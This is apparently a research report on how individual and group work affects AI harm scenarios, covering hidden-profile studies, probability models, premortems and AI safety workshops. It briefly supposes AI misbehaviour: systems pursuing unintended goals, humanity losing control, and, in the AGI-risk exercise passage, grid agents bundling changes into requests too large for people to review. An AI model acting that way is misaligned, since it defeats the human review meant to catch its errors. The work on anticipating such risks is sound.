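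Later studies support this result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group* reports that, in a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, hidden-profile groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants in a way that gave them a common goal, but most groups still chose the inferior option.

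Discussing facts that only some members have helps a group make a better decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that all members had, but only how much they discussed the other facts affected the quality of their decision.

A facilitator may draw out everything that participants know and still see them settle on the wrong option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals a written record of a discussion in which every fact had come up. These people hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even with no group to rush or silence them. The proposed reason is that people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer.

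One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

The grid example could easily become a hidden profile. All four participants have heard of hackers, so each can contribute something to the security analyst's route. Only the developer knows that the undo tool depends on the agents, and only the regulator knows that approval has become a formality. The group might spend most of its hour on the attacker because everyone can talk about that danger.

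### What a majority keeps and what it drops

Stasser and Titus also recorded which candidate each member preferred before the discussion. In 31 groups, at least three of the four members initially preferred the same candidate, and 30 of those groups chose that candidate. In 25 of these groups, a single member had preferred someone else, and that member's candidate never won.

Suppose that a group settles on risks in the same way, keeping those that most members had already named. Let each of five people spot a certain risk with probability p, independently of the others. The pooled list contains the risk unless all five miss it:

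P(at least one of five) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

A majority names it if three, four or five people do:

P(at least three of five) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three people spot the risk, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. At p = 0.2 the three terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, which add up to about 0.06.

| Chance that one person spots the risk | Chance that the pooled list contains it | Chance that at least three people name it |
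|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

If there are 50 relevant risks, 10 of them easy to spot (p = 0.7) and 40 hard (p = 0.2), the pooled list contains about 37 of them on average, including 27 of the hard ones. The majority list contains about 11 on average, including only two of the hard ones. The majority rule therefore drops the least obvious risks, which may still be quite likely and very harmful.

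The difference grows with group size. With ten people and p = 0.2, the pooled list contains the risk with probability 0.89, but the probability that at least six people name it falls to 0.006.

These calculations assume that everyone has the same chance of spotting the risk and that one person's success is unrelated to another's. The second assumption probably fails for people who have attended the same course. Suppose that an opening talk touches on the risk in half of all sessions. In those sessions each person spots it with probability 0.4, and in the others nobody does. Each person's average chance is still 0.2, but the chance that the pooled list contains the risk drops from 0.67 to 0.46, while the chance that a majority spots it rises from 0.06 to 0.16. In the extreme case where all five people think exactly alike, both chances are 0.2 and the group is no more likely to find the risk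 than one person working alone.

Specialists violate the first assumption and have the opposite effect. If one person is certain to spot the risk and the other four never would, the average chance is again 0.2, but the pooled list always contains the risk and the majority never names it. The grid example is similar, since four people with different jobs wrote four different routes. An organiser can therefore gain more by inviting people with different knowledge than by inviting more people.

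The majority calculation probably understates the chance that a group keeps a sound risk, because someone who didn't think of the risk may still recognise it when a colleague describes it. If everyone accepted every sound risk on hearing it, the group would keep the whole pooled list, and the chance at p = 0.2 would be 0.67 rather than 0.06. Real groups probably fall somewhere between, depending on how easy it is to see that a risk is sound. But Stroebe and colleagues report that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones, so a group may still pass over an unusual route to harm in favour of a familiar one, even when everybody has read both.

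### How discussion strengthens a view

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. A group that begins mildly worried about an outside attacker may end up very worried.

One explanation is that members hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Stasser and Titus, who take this idea from Burnstein and Vinokur, illustrate it with a group of three who must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B. Everyone knows the four facts for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows a different fifth fact for A. Each member therefore starts with a slight preference for A, based on five facts against four. If they tell each other everything, they finish with a stronger preference, based on seven against four.

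In this example the group is right to become more confident, because it has learned something. But people can also move towards the popular view without learning new facts. In the student president experiment, 67 percent of the fully informed participants preferred A before the discussion and 85 percent did afterwards, although they had all read the same descriptions. The discussion may have helped them weigh those facts better, or they may have followed the majority.

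The grid company learns something about its grid if the engineer becomes more worried about an attack because the analyst has explained how the agents check an order, but not if the engineer becomes more worried because the other three are. An organiser can tell these causes apart only by collecting private estimates before the discussion and asking afterwards which new fact changed each person's mind.

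### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem is a review of a plan in which participants assume that the plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in 2007. A leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person works alone to write down reasons for the failure, including any they would normally keep to themselves because of politeness or office politics. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the group has recorded them all. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

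A premortem works backward from the harm, like a fault tree, but requires no diagram. It also gives people permission to criticise. Klein describes a military software project in which a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Collins explains in *The premortem* that there is less experimental evidence for the technique than its popularity might suggest. Klein cited a single study, in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein wrote that the method improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30 percent, but the experiment could not have shown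 this because the researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons.

Veinott and colleagues tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 university students who evaluated a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem condition. This shows that the method can lower people's confidence, which is useful if they were overconfident, but not that they found the right problems.

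Gallop and Bischoff addressed that question more directly in 2016. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

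They were also better at finding the "black swans", meaning hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events, that people had missed in the historical project on which the exercise was based. The study is unusually useful because the researchers could compare the risks the teams found with what had gone wrong. Still, it's hard to say which part of the technique produced the gain. If the teams followed Klein's procedure, they wrote alone before they talked, and the brainstorming research suggests that this step by itself would have given them more ideas.

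None of these three experiments compared a group that worked together with the pooled list of people who did the same task alone. Such comparisons are scarce in research on plans and risks. Veinott (2020) notes that few studies have systematically examined how individual and group brainstorming affect people's confidence in a plan. The case for having people identify risks separately therefore relies mostly on studies of brainstorming about other subjects.

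Participants in a premortem of an AI scenario assume at the start that the failure has happened, so how easily they explain it is not evidence that it will happen. Anyone who wants probabilities needs to ask for them separately.

### Where groups do better

Groups have a clear advantage on tasks where a member can demonstrate the right answer. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished these tasks from matters of judgement, such as choosing a president. Suppose each of five people has a 0.2 chance of solving a puzzle, and anyone who solves it can prove the solution to the rest. The group succeeds whenever at least one member does, which happens with probability 0.67. The formula is the same as for the pooled list, but here the group also knows which answer is correct.

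People working in a group can correct each other's mistakes about some parts of a route to harm. If the developer claims that the undo tool depends on the agents, the engineer can check the system diagram. If the engineer forgets that a third line could carry some of the load, someone who knows the network can point it out. When people work alone and their lists are pooled, nobody makes these corrections, so the pooled list includes their mistakes as well as their discoveries.

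Majority agreement removes many of those mistakes. If each of five people has a 0.1 chance of making the same mistaken claim, the claim has a 0.41 chance of entering the pooled list but only a 0.009 chance of getting a majority. This is probably the best argument for convergence, and also its main weakness, because the majority rule also excludes dangers that only one person notices. The group has to examine the reasons for a claim to tell such a danger from a mistake.

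Group members can also combine facts through discussion, which they cannot do by voting alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each person has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so they would vote unanimously for guilt. If they shared all their evidence, they would have two reasons to convict and three to acquit, and should acquit. The example is a hidden profile, so the experiments suggest that many groups would fail to combine the evidence even if they discussed the case.

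The benefit could be larger for a route with several links. For example, a route to a blackout might have three necessary links, and each of five people might independently know each link with probability 0.5.

| Method | Calculation | Chance of finding the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.5³ | 0.13 |
| Pooled list of five people's complete routes | 1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁵ | 0.49 |
| Five people who share every link they know | (1 − 0.5⁵)³ | 0.91 |

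The last figure is an upper limit, because it assumes a full exchange that real groups rarely manage. But the brainstorming experiments would not have detected this kind of advantage, because they counted separate ideas and did not count combinations of them. The grid company might get much of the benefit by having people write down single links as well as finished routes, then asking the group to connect the links.

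The gains from discussion can be small. Collins, in *Group decision making*, reports a result in which the average group decision was only slightly better than a majority vote, by 66 percent to 62. Gains also depend on who is in the group. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which pairs with similar ability did better than the better member did alone, but pairs with very different ability did worse. In a safety course, pairing an expert with a beginner may therefore help the beginner learn but make the scenario worse.

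Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group can decide better than its members if it discusses enough information, weighs it thoroughly, and does both without bias. So more time for discussion would help only if people spent it on facts that not all of them already knew.

### Scenarios that nobody can check

An AI scenario set ten years from now has no known correct answer, which affects how far each of these findings applies. Production blocking probably still applies, because it comes from taking turns, whatever the subject. It applies most directly when participants list many risks, and less directly when each writes one long scenario, because the experiments counted the short ideas people produced in about 15 minutes. Some evidence suggests that working separately helps more when the problem is loosely defined. In two laboratory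 experiments by Schooler, individuals searched more broadly than groups when the problem was open or poorly defined, but groups did equally well when it was well defined and had a restricted solution. The question "How could AI agents cause a long blackout?" is much closer to the open kind.

The hidden-profile results need more caution because researchers arranged the facts so that those known to every member favoured the wrong choice. Outside the laboratory, the facts everybody knows may well favour the right one. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* adds that laboratory groups have generally had more information than groups get in real life. Stasser and Titus used "best" to mean only the candidate whom the group's combined information supported most. No group has all the facts about a future harm from AI, even when its members pool what they know, so there may be no best scenario for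 it to miss. The experiments do show how easily a group can ignore something one of its members knows, and this is no less likely when the subject is AI.

The majority calculation is more worrying when nobody can check the result. A lone member with the right answer to a puzzle can prove it, but can only argue about whether governments would shut down a profitable AI system in time. That member is closer to the position of the single dissenters in the student president experiment, none of whom won. Later events will not always settle who was right, because a warning may have prevented the harm.

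Most scenarios mix claims that can be checked now with forecasts. The company can find out this afternoon whether the undo tool depends on the agents, so the four participants should discuss that question and correct each other. Whether an outsider will try to exploit the agents within five years is a forecast. Forecasting panels are a better source of evidence on how to combine such judgements, because the answers to some of their questions become known. Until the answer is known, the company loses little by keeping the four estimates separate, and it can see how far apart they are.

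## Courses and workshops where people write AI scenarios alone, then together

A course on AI safety could test much of this on its own students. Each student would write a scenario of harm alone, the group would agree on a shared scenario, and the teacher would keep both versions and compare the risks in them. We know of no published report of a training that did all of this, but several courses and workshops have included parts of the procedure, and the people who ran them have described how it went.

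The closest match is a student exercise in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), which describes three pilot studies. The students discussed a scenario about a chatbot and made recommendations. They largely agreed on privacy, data protection and transparency, and they wanted the chatbot to be a first point of contact rather than a replacement for a person. Afterwards they said the discussion had led to different recommendations than they would have made individually. One student would have prioritized sustainability if working alone, but the group focused on shared concerns such as data privacy.

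This fits the majority calculation, in which a group drops a risk that one person notices and keeps one that most people notice. But it's only one student's remark about what they would have done. The group may also have been right, since a chatbot could easily do more harm by leaking personal details than by using electricity.

The same exercise raises a problem with comparing individual written drafts to group work. Some students found it hard to read aloud and take notes, and those who struggled with notes tended to write poorer reflections. A thin individual scenario may therefore come from someone who had plenty of ideas but trouble writing them down. If one fluent member then writes up the group's discussion, the group scenario will look better because of that person's writing rather than the discussion.

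### A workshop on the path to superintelligence

The fullest account of people writing AI scenarios alone and then discussing them comes from the workshop on artificial superintelligence (ASI) that Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin organised in 2024. In June 2021, the research group AI Impacts had invited people to an earlier online workshop to write "vignettes", short histories of a future with advanced AI. Participants would read each other's vignettes, criticise the implausible parts, amend their own and repeat. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop AI Impacts*, includes a sample criticism: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" A writer working alone can easily forget to ask this kind of question about a missing barrier. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* for that workshop, and Lifland and Griffin took it as one of their models.

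Their own workshop had three sessions. In the first, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, running from the present to ASI. In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised the scenarios. The third was for free discussion and further revision, with a short time for feedback at the end.

Probability questions guided the second session. Besides the date of ASI, readers estimated how likely humanity was to lose control of its future ("disempowerment") and how likely a good future was, if someone's scenario came true up to a certain stage. The method helps people find out what they disagree about, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in the third stage of a scenario a company hands most of its AI research over to its own AI systems. Two readers both put the chance of disempowerment at 50 percent if this happens and at 5 percent if it doesn't. One of them thinks the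 handover is 80 percent likely and the other thinks it is 10 percent likely. Their overall estimates are

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41 and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095.

The two readers agree about the danger of advanced AI once a company has handed over its research. They disagree about whether a company would do so, a narrower question on which they could look for evidence. If they compared only these totals, 41 percent and about 10 percent, they might spend an hour arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

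The questions are harder to answer than the example suggests, because each stage of a real scenario has many details. A reader who imagines that the third stage has come true by 2027 has also learned that AI is advancing quickly, and will probably move their date for ASI for that reason alone. Two readers can give different answers just because they assumed different details.

Twenty-three people filled in the feedback survey, and nearly all said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, so the organisers concluded that a workshop with much more emphasis on writing might be better. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it made people do something they had already wanted to do.

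His remark affects how far the survey result applies elsewhere. People who come to a workshop to write a scenario will probably enjoy it, but students on a compulsory course may not. The survey is good evidence that the format is practical and that this audience liked it, but not that the discussion failed to improve the scenarios, since a participant can find a discussion tedious and still correct a mistake because of it. To find out whether the discussion helped, someone would have to judge the drafts from before and after it and compare them with drafts by people who had revised alone.

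Participants published six scenarios, three of them anonymously, or about one for every four people who answered the survey. The other participants may have kept theirs private because they were less confident or had more unusual views. The published set therefore can't serve as a pooled list for the workshop.

### Two variants of the workshop

Romeo Dean and a co-organiser ran a modified version for AISST, a student AI safety group at Harvard. The students read and discussed for two hours, then spent four hours alternating between silent writing and talking in small groups. Unlike scenarios written in full before any exchange, these are not independent in their later stages, because a student who reads a colleague's first stage can borrow from it when writing the second.

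The organisers also stopped asking students for the probability of ASI and of catastrophe after each other's scenarios, which they thought was an improvement. Instead, students forecast AI systems' results on seven benchmarks (standard tests) as of 31 January 2025, including GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a system repairs faults in real software. Seven was too many for the time available, and the organisers would have preferred about three.

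The benchmark forecasts could be checked much sooner than the students' stories about ASI. A student who expected rapid progress in software had to put a number on it, and within a year or so it would be clear whether the number was roughly right. However, a good benchmark forecast supports only the early steps of a scenario. It doesn't help much in judging whether a government would respond to the progress or whether a safeguard would hold.

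*[Your name]’s AGI scenario*, the template for writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), appears to come from a shorter version of the workshop that its organisers ran at The Curve conference in late 2024. It reduces the five stages to two, with 35 minutes for the period up to the first AGI and 40 minutes for what follows. The organisers advise allowing longer if possible. Scenarios go automatically into a shared folder unless participants remove them, which should produce a more complete collection than asking for volunteers afterwards.

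The template also lists questions that participants can answer, which probably influence the results a good deal. They cover who builds AGI first, which safety techniques the developer uses, whether anyone steals the model, what goals the system has and whether countries coordinate. If many scenarios from one session include a theft, the organisers can't tell how many writers would have thought of it unprompted. None of the questions concerns ordinary organisations that come to depend on AI, so the grid engineer's two worn power lines and the manual restart that nobody has practised would have no obvious place in a scenario based on them.

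### One scenario by people who disagree

Lifland and Dean later worked on a shared scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes in detail how superhuman AI could arrive within a few years. In an interview on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team wrote it because they thought there were no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

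This was a writing project rather than a training exercise, and it was far larger than a course could manage. Hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to the acknowledgements of its publisher, the AI Futures Project. An outside group supplied independent forecasts. David Abecassis, an early adviser, wrote an alternative branch of the story, which preserves some of the variety that a single narrative leaves out.

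The five authors disagreed about when the events would happen. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario shows roughly their mode, the single most likely date, rather than their median, the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. The two can be years apart. Suppose someone gives the following chances for the arrival of superhuman AI.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
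|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A scenario set in 2027 shows this person's most likely single year, although they think there is an 80 percent chance that the real date is later. A reader who sees only the story could easily take it as a prediction that AI will arrive in 2027. The table or a list of the authors' separate dates would have prevented this mistake.

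A group can also agree on the possible routes without agreeing on how likely they are. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tree that a team built together to show the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Each user enters their own probabilities for the branches, sees which assumptions most affect their total, and compares their figures with other people's to find the main points of disagreement. The tree serves the same purpose as the probability questions in the 2024 workshop, and it keeps every person's estimate. However, users can't enter probabilities for routes the team left out, so the tree can't show disagreements about them.

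### BlueDot Impact's exercises in 2024

The role-play about a sudden release of powerful AI was part of the first session of BlueDot Impact's AI alignment course in March 2024. In it, a fictional company has a new system that can do many remote jobs, and the company could run millions of copies for a fraction of what human workers cost. In internal tests, the system usually, but not always, did what people wanted. It was trained to discourage misuse, but users can still get round the restrictions. The facilitator therefore gives the group material for several routes to harm, including sudden unemployment, deliberate misuse and mistakes by the system.

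Participants first write down, alone, what the release could lead to, what they would try to achieve, and who could stop the release. They then develop a plan together, while the facilitator encourages them to make their ideas concrete and debate the pros and cons.

The breaking news then removes the most obvious barrier, intervention by world leaders. North Korea demands that the United States provide resources for its nuclear weapons programme, and threatens to use the stolen model. Participants consider how North Korea might carry out this threat, how well the world could withstand it, and whether a settlement would prevent the same threat in future. The last question is useful in any scenario, because a response that ends one crisis can make the next more likely.

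Participants work alone for 13 of the 37 minutes. Each person has a row in a table for individual ideas, and the group's plan goes underneath, so a teacher who saved the document could see which ideas reached the plan. But everybody types in the same document, so people can read their neighbours' rows while they are still thinking. For another activity in the same session, BlueDot Impact lets participants make notes elsewhere and paste them in afterwards. Requiring that here would keep the first ideas separate without adding time.

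A teacher would learn more from these records about responses to harm than about harm itself, because the group produces a plan and never has to write out a complete route to harm. The discussion of software failures earlier in the session is more useful for studying those routes. Each participant studies a real failure of a complex software system beforehand, then considers what a similar failure would mean if AI systems had taken over most jobs or much of government decision-making.

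An exercise in the second session comes close to measuring how discussion changes people's views. Participants vote on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", and BlueDot Impact tells them to go with their gut response. They spend five minutes voting, ten discussing their differences in pairs and 15 talking as a group. At the end they write a takeaway, which may include a change of opinion, but they don't vote again. A second vote would show whether the group had moved further in the direction it already leaned, as the research on polarization predicts.

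Another activity in that session addresses the problem of facts that only one person knows. Each participant has researched a case of misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursued something its designers did not intend. In pairs, one person teaches their case to the other for seven minutes, without notes, and then they swap. When the group reconvenes, the facilitator picks a few people to explain the case their partner taught them.

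After the pairs have met, two people know each case instead of one. If each person who knows a case mentions it with probability 0.3, the chance that it comes up in open discussion rises from 0.3 to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. For the people the facilitator picks, it rises to nearly 1. But the plan allows 21 minutes for two to four people, so a group of eight with eight different cases would hear at most half of them. The same method would suit the grid company. The engineer would have to explain the developer's undo tool to the others, and the developer would have to explain the worn lines, so neither would need to find a moment to raise their own point.

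### What changed by 2026

BlueDot Impact replaced these session plans in June 2024. By March 2026 it taught routes to harm in the third unit of a different course, *AGI Strategy*. The reading list for BlueDot's *Pathways to Harm* takes 55 minutes and covers general accounts of AI catastrophe, AI systems that overpower humanity, bioterrorism, and coups in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Cyberattacks are among the optional topics. Students in 2026 read about specific threats and then mapped them, whereas students in 2024 had started with failures of ordinary software and reasoned from those to AI. The two courses have different aims, so this change may be due as much to the subject as to any lesson from the earlier exercises.

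The newer approach has a clear advantage for teaching, because everyone who finishes the unit has met the main threats that researchers discuss. Its effect on what a group can discover is less certain, and it may make the group less likely to think of threats outside the readings. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five students would have named any given threat with probability 0.2. The readings raise this to 0.9 for the threats they cover but lower it to 0.1 for the others, because students have less attention left for them.

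| | Chance that the pooled list contains it | Chance that at least three students name it |
|---|---|---|
| Any threat, without readings | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Threat in the readings | Nearly 1 | 0.99 |
| Threat not in the readings | 0.41 | 0.009 |

A group that decides by majority would then agree almost entirely on what it had just read, and the agreement might look like independent confirmation. Nobody has measured whether the readings have this effect. To avoid it, a teacher could have students write for ten minutes before they open the first text.

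### How prompts affect what people write

Some evidence suggests that students follow the prompts they are given. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, students individually described the possible impacts of an AI system before and after filling in an impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's likely effects. One group considered a hiring system and another a general-purpose product. Students in both groups began with familiar concerns, such as accuracy, privacy, biased data and transparency, and also named some specific to their case.

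Some of the concerns in the later answers matched questions in the students' questionnaires. For example, only one of the questionnaires asked about effects on children under 18. After the exercise, more students also suggested ways to reduce harm, such as checking whether a recording was real or generated by AI. So a good prompt can help a person notice more, even without discussion. But everyone who uses the same questionnaire gets the same additions, which makes the group's ideas less varied.

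*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions that deliberately give participants prompts and rely on groups to choose among the results. After a 30-minute introduction, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes on a supplied case, then 45 to 60 minutes comparing their work with other groups. A deliberately incomplete checklist, based on seven European ethics requirements from human oversight to accountability, helps participants who don't know where to begin. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge the objection that people tick the boxes and assume the work is finished, so they leave time for debate.

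The groups choose the most serious and complex problems rather than trying to find every one, because engineers in real projects can't give equal attention to everything. The exercise is designed to make each group converge, and it has no stage in which people first write alone. Prégent and Grinbaum warn trainers that participants may defer to the most experienced member, and that technical experts may narrow the discussion too early. Either could remove an unusual risk before anybody has written it down. When several groups work on the same case, the comparison at the end recovers some of the variety, because one group may keep a risk that another dropped. Five minutes of silent writing before the group work would preserve more of it.

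After choosing the problems, each group selects barriers against them from a list of technical and organisational measures. If time remains, the group considers how one barrier could weaken another protection. Detailed audit logs, for example, make it easier to hold people accountable but can expose private information. The grid company would face a similar trade-off if it kept complete records of its agents' decisions. Staff could trace a faulty update more quickly, but an intruder who found the records would learn which orders the agents accept without question.

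*An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk* describes a more demanding way to test barriers. A participant writes a proposal for avoiding a catastrophe from AGI, then switches roles and writes down its flaws. This repeats over several rounds, and discussion with other people is an important part of the exercise. In the grid case, someone might propose that a person approve every major change. The obvious flaw is that the agents send hundreds of requests a day. The next version limits the number of requests, but the agents then combine many small changes into one large request that nobody can understand. After a few rounds, the writer may notice that every version fails because people can't review work as fast as the agents produce it. That is a more general lesson than a single scenario would give, although the exercise doesn't show how likely any of the failures is.

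Participants can also write scenarios in which things go well. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes workshops on online safety in which each participant spent about 15 minutes writing an optimistic story, set two years ahead, about generative AI reducing harm in their own field. The sessions ended with participants reading their stories aloud and discussing them for about 45 minutes. To write such a story, participants have to explain how a barrier to harm works, while in a disaster story they can simply state that it failed. An organiser could use both kinds of story and ask what would have to change for the optimistic one to end as the disaster story does.

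### Measuring the effect of the group stage

The formats differ widely in how much time people spend alone and in whether the group has to agree on anything.

| Exercise | Time alone | Time together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 workshop on ASI | First of three sessions | The other two, mixed with revision | Separate scenarios |
| BlueDot Impact's role-play | 13 minutes | 24 minutes | One plan per group |
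| Online safety workshops | About 15 minutes | About 45 minutes | Separate stories |
| Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions | No separate stage | 90 minutes, then 45 to 60 with other groups | One set of priorities per group |

None of the exercises had people write full scenarios or stories alone and then agree on a shared one. In two, people wrote first and then talked, but didn't produce a shared scenario or story. In two others, groups agreed on something without starting from full individual scenarios. The exercises therefore can't be used to calculate what convergence adds or removes. They also had no comparison group, so they can't be used to estimate coverage, and most of what people wrote is about a future that hasn't arrived.

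A teacher could collect much better evidence with small changes to the lesson. Students would write their scenarios in private documents, and the teacher would save them before anyone talked. After the group had written its shared scenario, two readers would mark every route, and every link within a route, as kept, dropped or added. The readers shouldn't know which texts came first.

Routes to harm that first come up in the group discussion may result from the extra time to think, because the group stage always comes second. Suppose five students write down nine different routes between them, and two more come up in the discussion. If another five students spend the same period revising alone and think of three more between them, the extra time is enough to explain the gain. To compare the two arrangements, the teacher would need to assign students to them at random and repeat the exercise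 over several terms, since a class of 30 provides only three groups of five for each.

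## Expert workshops and role-play with AI scenarios

Someone writing an AI scenario alone has to guess what every company, official and adversary in it would do. Expert workshops can replace some of those guesses with the views of people who have done those jobs, and role-play also lets participants respond to each other. In the main published exercises, participants didn't write scenarios alone first, so the results can't show what a group adds to its members' separate work. The results do provide evidence about how prompts affect what a group finds, and about routes to harm in which several actors react to one another.

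### One AI capability seen from three sides

Violet teaming examines a technology's benefits, possible misuse and necessary safeguards in a single exercise. Titus and Russell proposed it in 2023 as a blend of red-teaming (probing a system for weaknesses) and blue-teaming (fixing them). In *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), Batalis, Connors and colleagues describe a pilot workshop that they believe was the first to try it.

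The subject was using AI to monitor people and the environment for any disease-causing organism, rather than for a list of known ones. Experts worked in groups of four or five. The organisers tried to give each group someone who knew disease surveillance, someone who knew the technology, someone who had run or advised government programmes and someone who worked on security.

Each group followed one hypothetical AI capability through three sessions, with about an hour of discussion in each. Participants first played advisers to the US Department of Defense and recommended the capability that would help most. They then played a well-resourced group that wanted to cause harm, and decided whether the same capability was worth acquiring. Finally, they played government managers who had to put the capability into use despite the weaknesses they had just found.

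The groups found the capabilities they discussed of little use for designing a more dangerous pathogen, the fear that public debate about AI tools for biology often focused on at the time. Including these capabilities made a harmful plan slower and more complicated than simpler alternatives. The groups were more concerned about interference with the monitoring system, which could cause false alarms that distract from a real attack or leave officials unable to trust its warnings.

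The role that participants played explains much of this result. They had to say whether a malicious group would want the technology, given its other options, rather than whether it could contribute to harm, as almost any technology could. The same question would improve the security analyst's route in the grid example. If an outsider could cause the same blackout just as easily without the AI agents, restricting the agents won't prevent it.

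However, the groups had chosen capabilities for detecting pathogens, so it isn't very surprising that these were little help in designing pathogens. The conclusion doesn't extend to AI tools made for biological design. The experts also reached it through discussion and did not test it. Batalis and colleagues don't say how many groups took part or how many agreed.

The last session produced some barriers that engineers might not have considered. One group had imagined an intruder making the system display a false laboratory result. Better security software would make this less likely but couldn't rule it out, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory before acting on a serious result. In another case, policy experts explained that a promising proposal required legal powers that the agency in the scenario didn't have, and the group changed the proposal. The experiments on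 hidden profiles suggest that groups often fail to hear facts that only a few members know. This one may have come up because the group had to put the proposal into practice.

The organisers had told everyone at the start that a session on solutions would follow the one on misuse. They think this made people more candid, since pointing out a danger didn't mean opposing the technology.

Batalis and colleagues don't present their observations as a systematic evaluation, and they expect results to vary with the topic, the experts and the scenario. The organisers themselves judged which findings were new. They also had no comparison group that discussed only misuse, so the same experts might have reached the same findings in any well-run discussion.

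### Open prompts and ready-made scenarios

The organisers of the violet-teaming workshop left some details of the misuse session open. Groups sometimes lost time arguing about what to focus on, but the organisers thought the most valuable and original ideas came from these open discussions, which covered possibilities they hadn't imagined when planning the session. Detailed roles and constraints reduced unproductive "what if" debates. Batalis and colleagues therefore suggest open prompts for finding many possibilities, and detailed ones for testing a particular plan or comparing groups.

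For the grid company, an open prompt might be "How could our AI agents contribute to a long blackout?" A detailed one might state that an agent has installed a faulty update at two in the morning and ask what the staff would do next. The detailed prompt excludes the engineer's worn power lines from the start, but the group that receives it is more likely to discover that the undo tool depends on the same agents.

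The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), an Australian government guide for organisations, has three detailed scenarios. A chatbot gives customers misleading information, a recruitment tool may be discriminating against applicants, and a grant application written with generative AI contains inaccurate citations and claims. Three to five people, including the facilitator, see the scenario for the first time on the day. They spend 10 minutes on the introduction, 10 on a first discussion, 30 on updates that raise the pressure ("injects") and 10 on agreeing what to do. Facilitators may adapt the discussion but not the core of the scenario.

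Like BlueDot Impact's role-play, this exercise tests barriers rather than foresight, because participants learn at the start what is going wrong. If somebody says they would check the policy, the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. A team may discover that nobody ever wrote the policy, a gap that someone writing a scenario alone could easily miss by putting "staff follow the policy" and moving on.

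Some of the instructions also limit what a team can find. The National AI Centre tells facilitators to avoid technical detail, so a developer might never get to explain how the undo tool works. It also asks each team to finish with at most three priority issues and one to three actions. A short list is easier to act on, but the team could lose a fourth issue unless the facilitator notes it separately.

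Ready-made scenarios have other weaknesses, according to *AgentBnB* (2025), which proposes a browser-based alternative to traditional cybersecurity exercises. Heavy scripting makes the exercises predictable, and participants often have to play several roles at once. Many also neglect how legal, executive and operations teams depend on each other. This is probably the most serious weakness for AI scenarios, because a route to harm can run between two teams that have each done their job properly.

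### RAND's simulated committee

RAND's Day After AGI exercises also start from a scenario written by the organisers, but the participants have to advise on a national crisis. Ten to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each exercise lasts two hours, requires no preparation and is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

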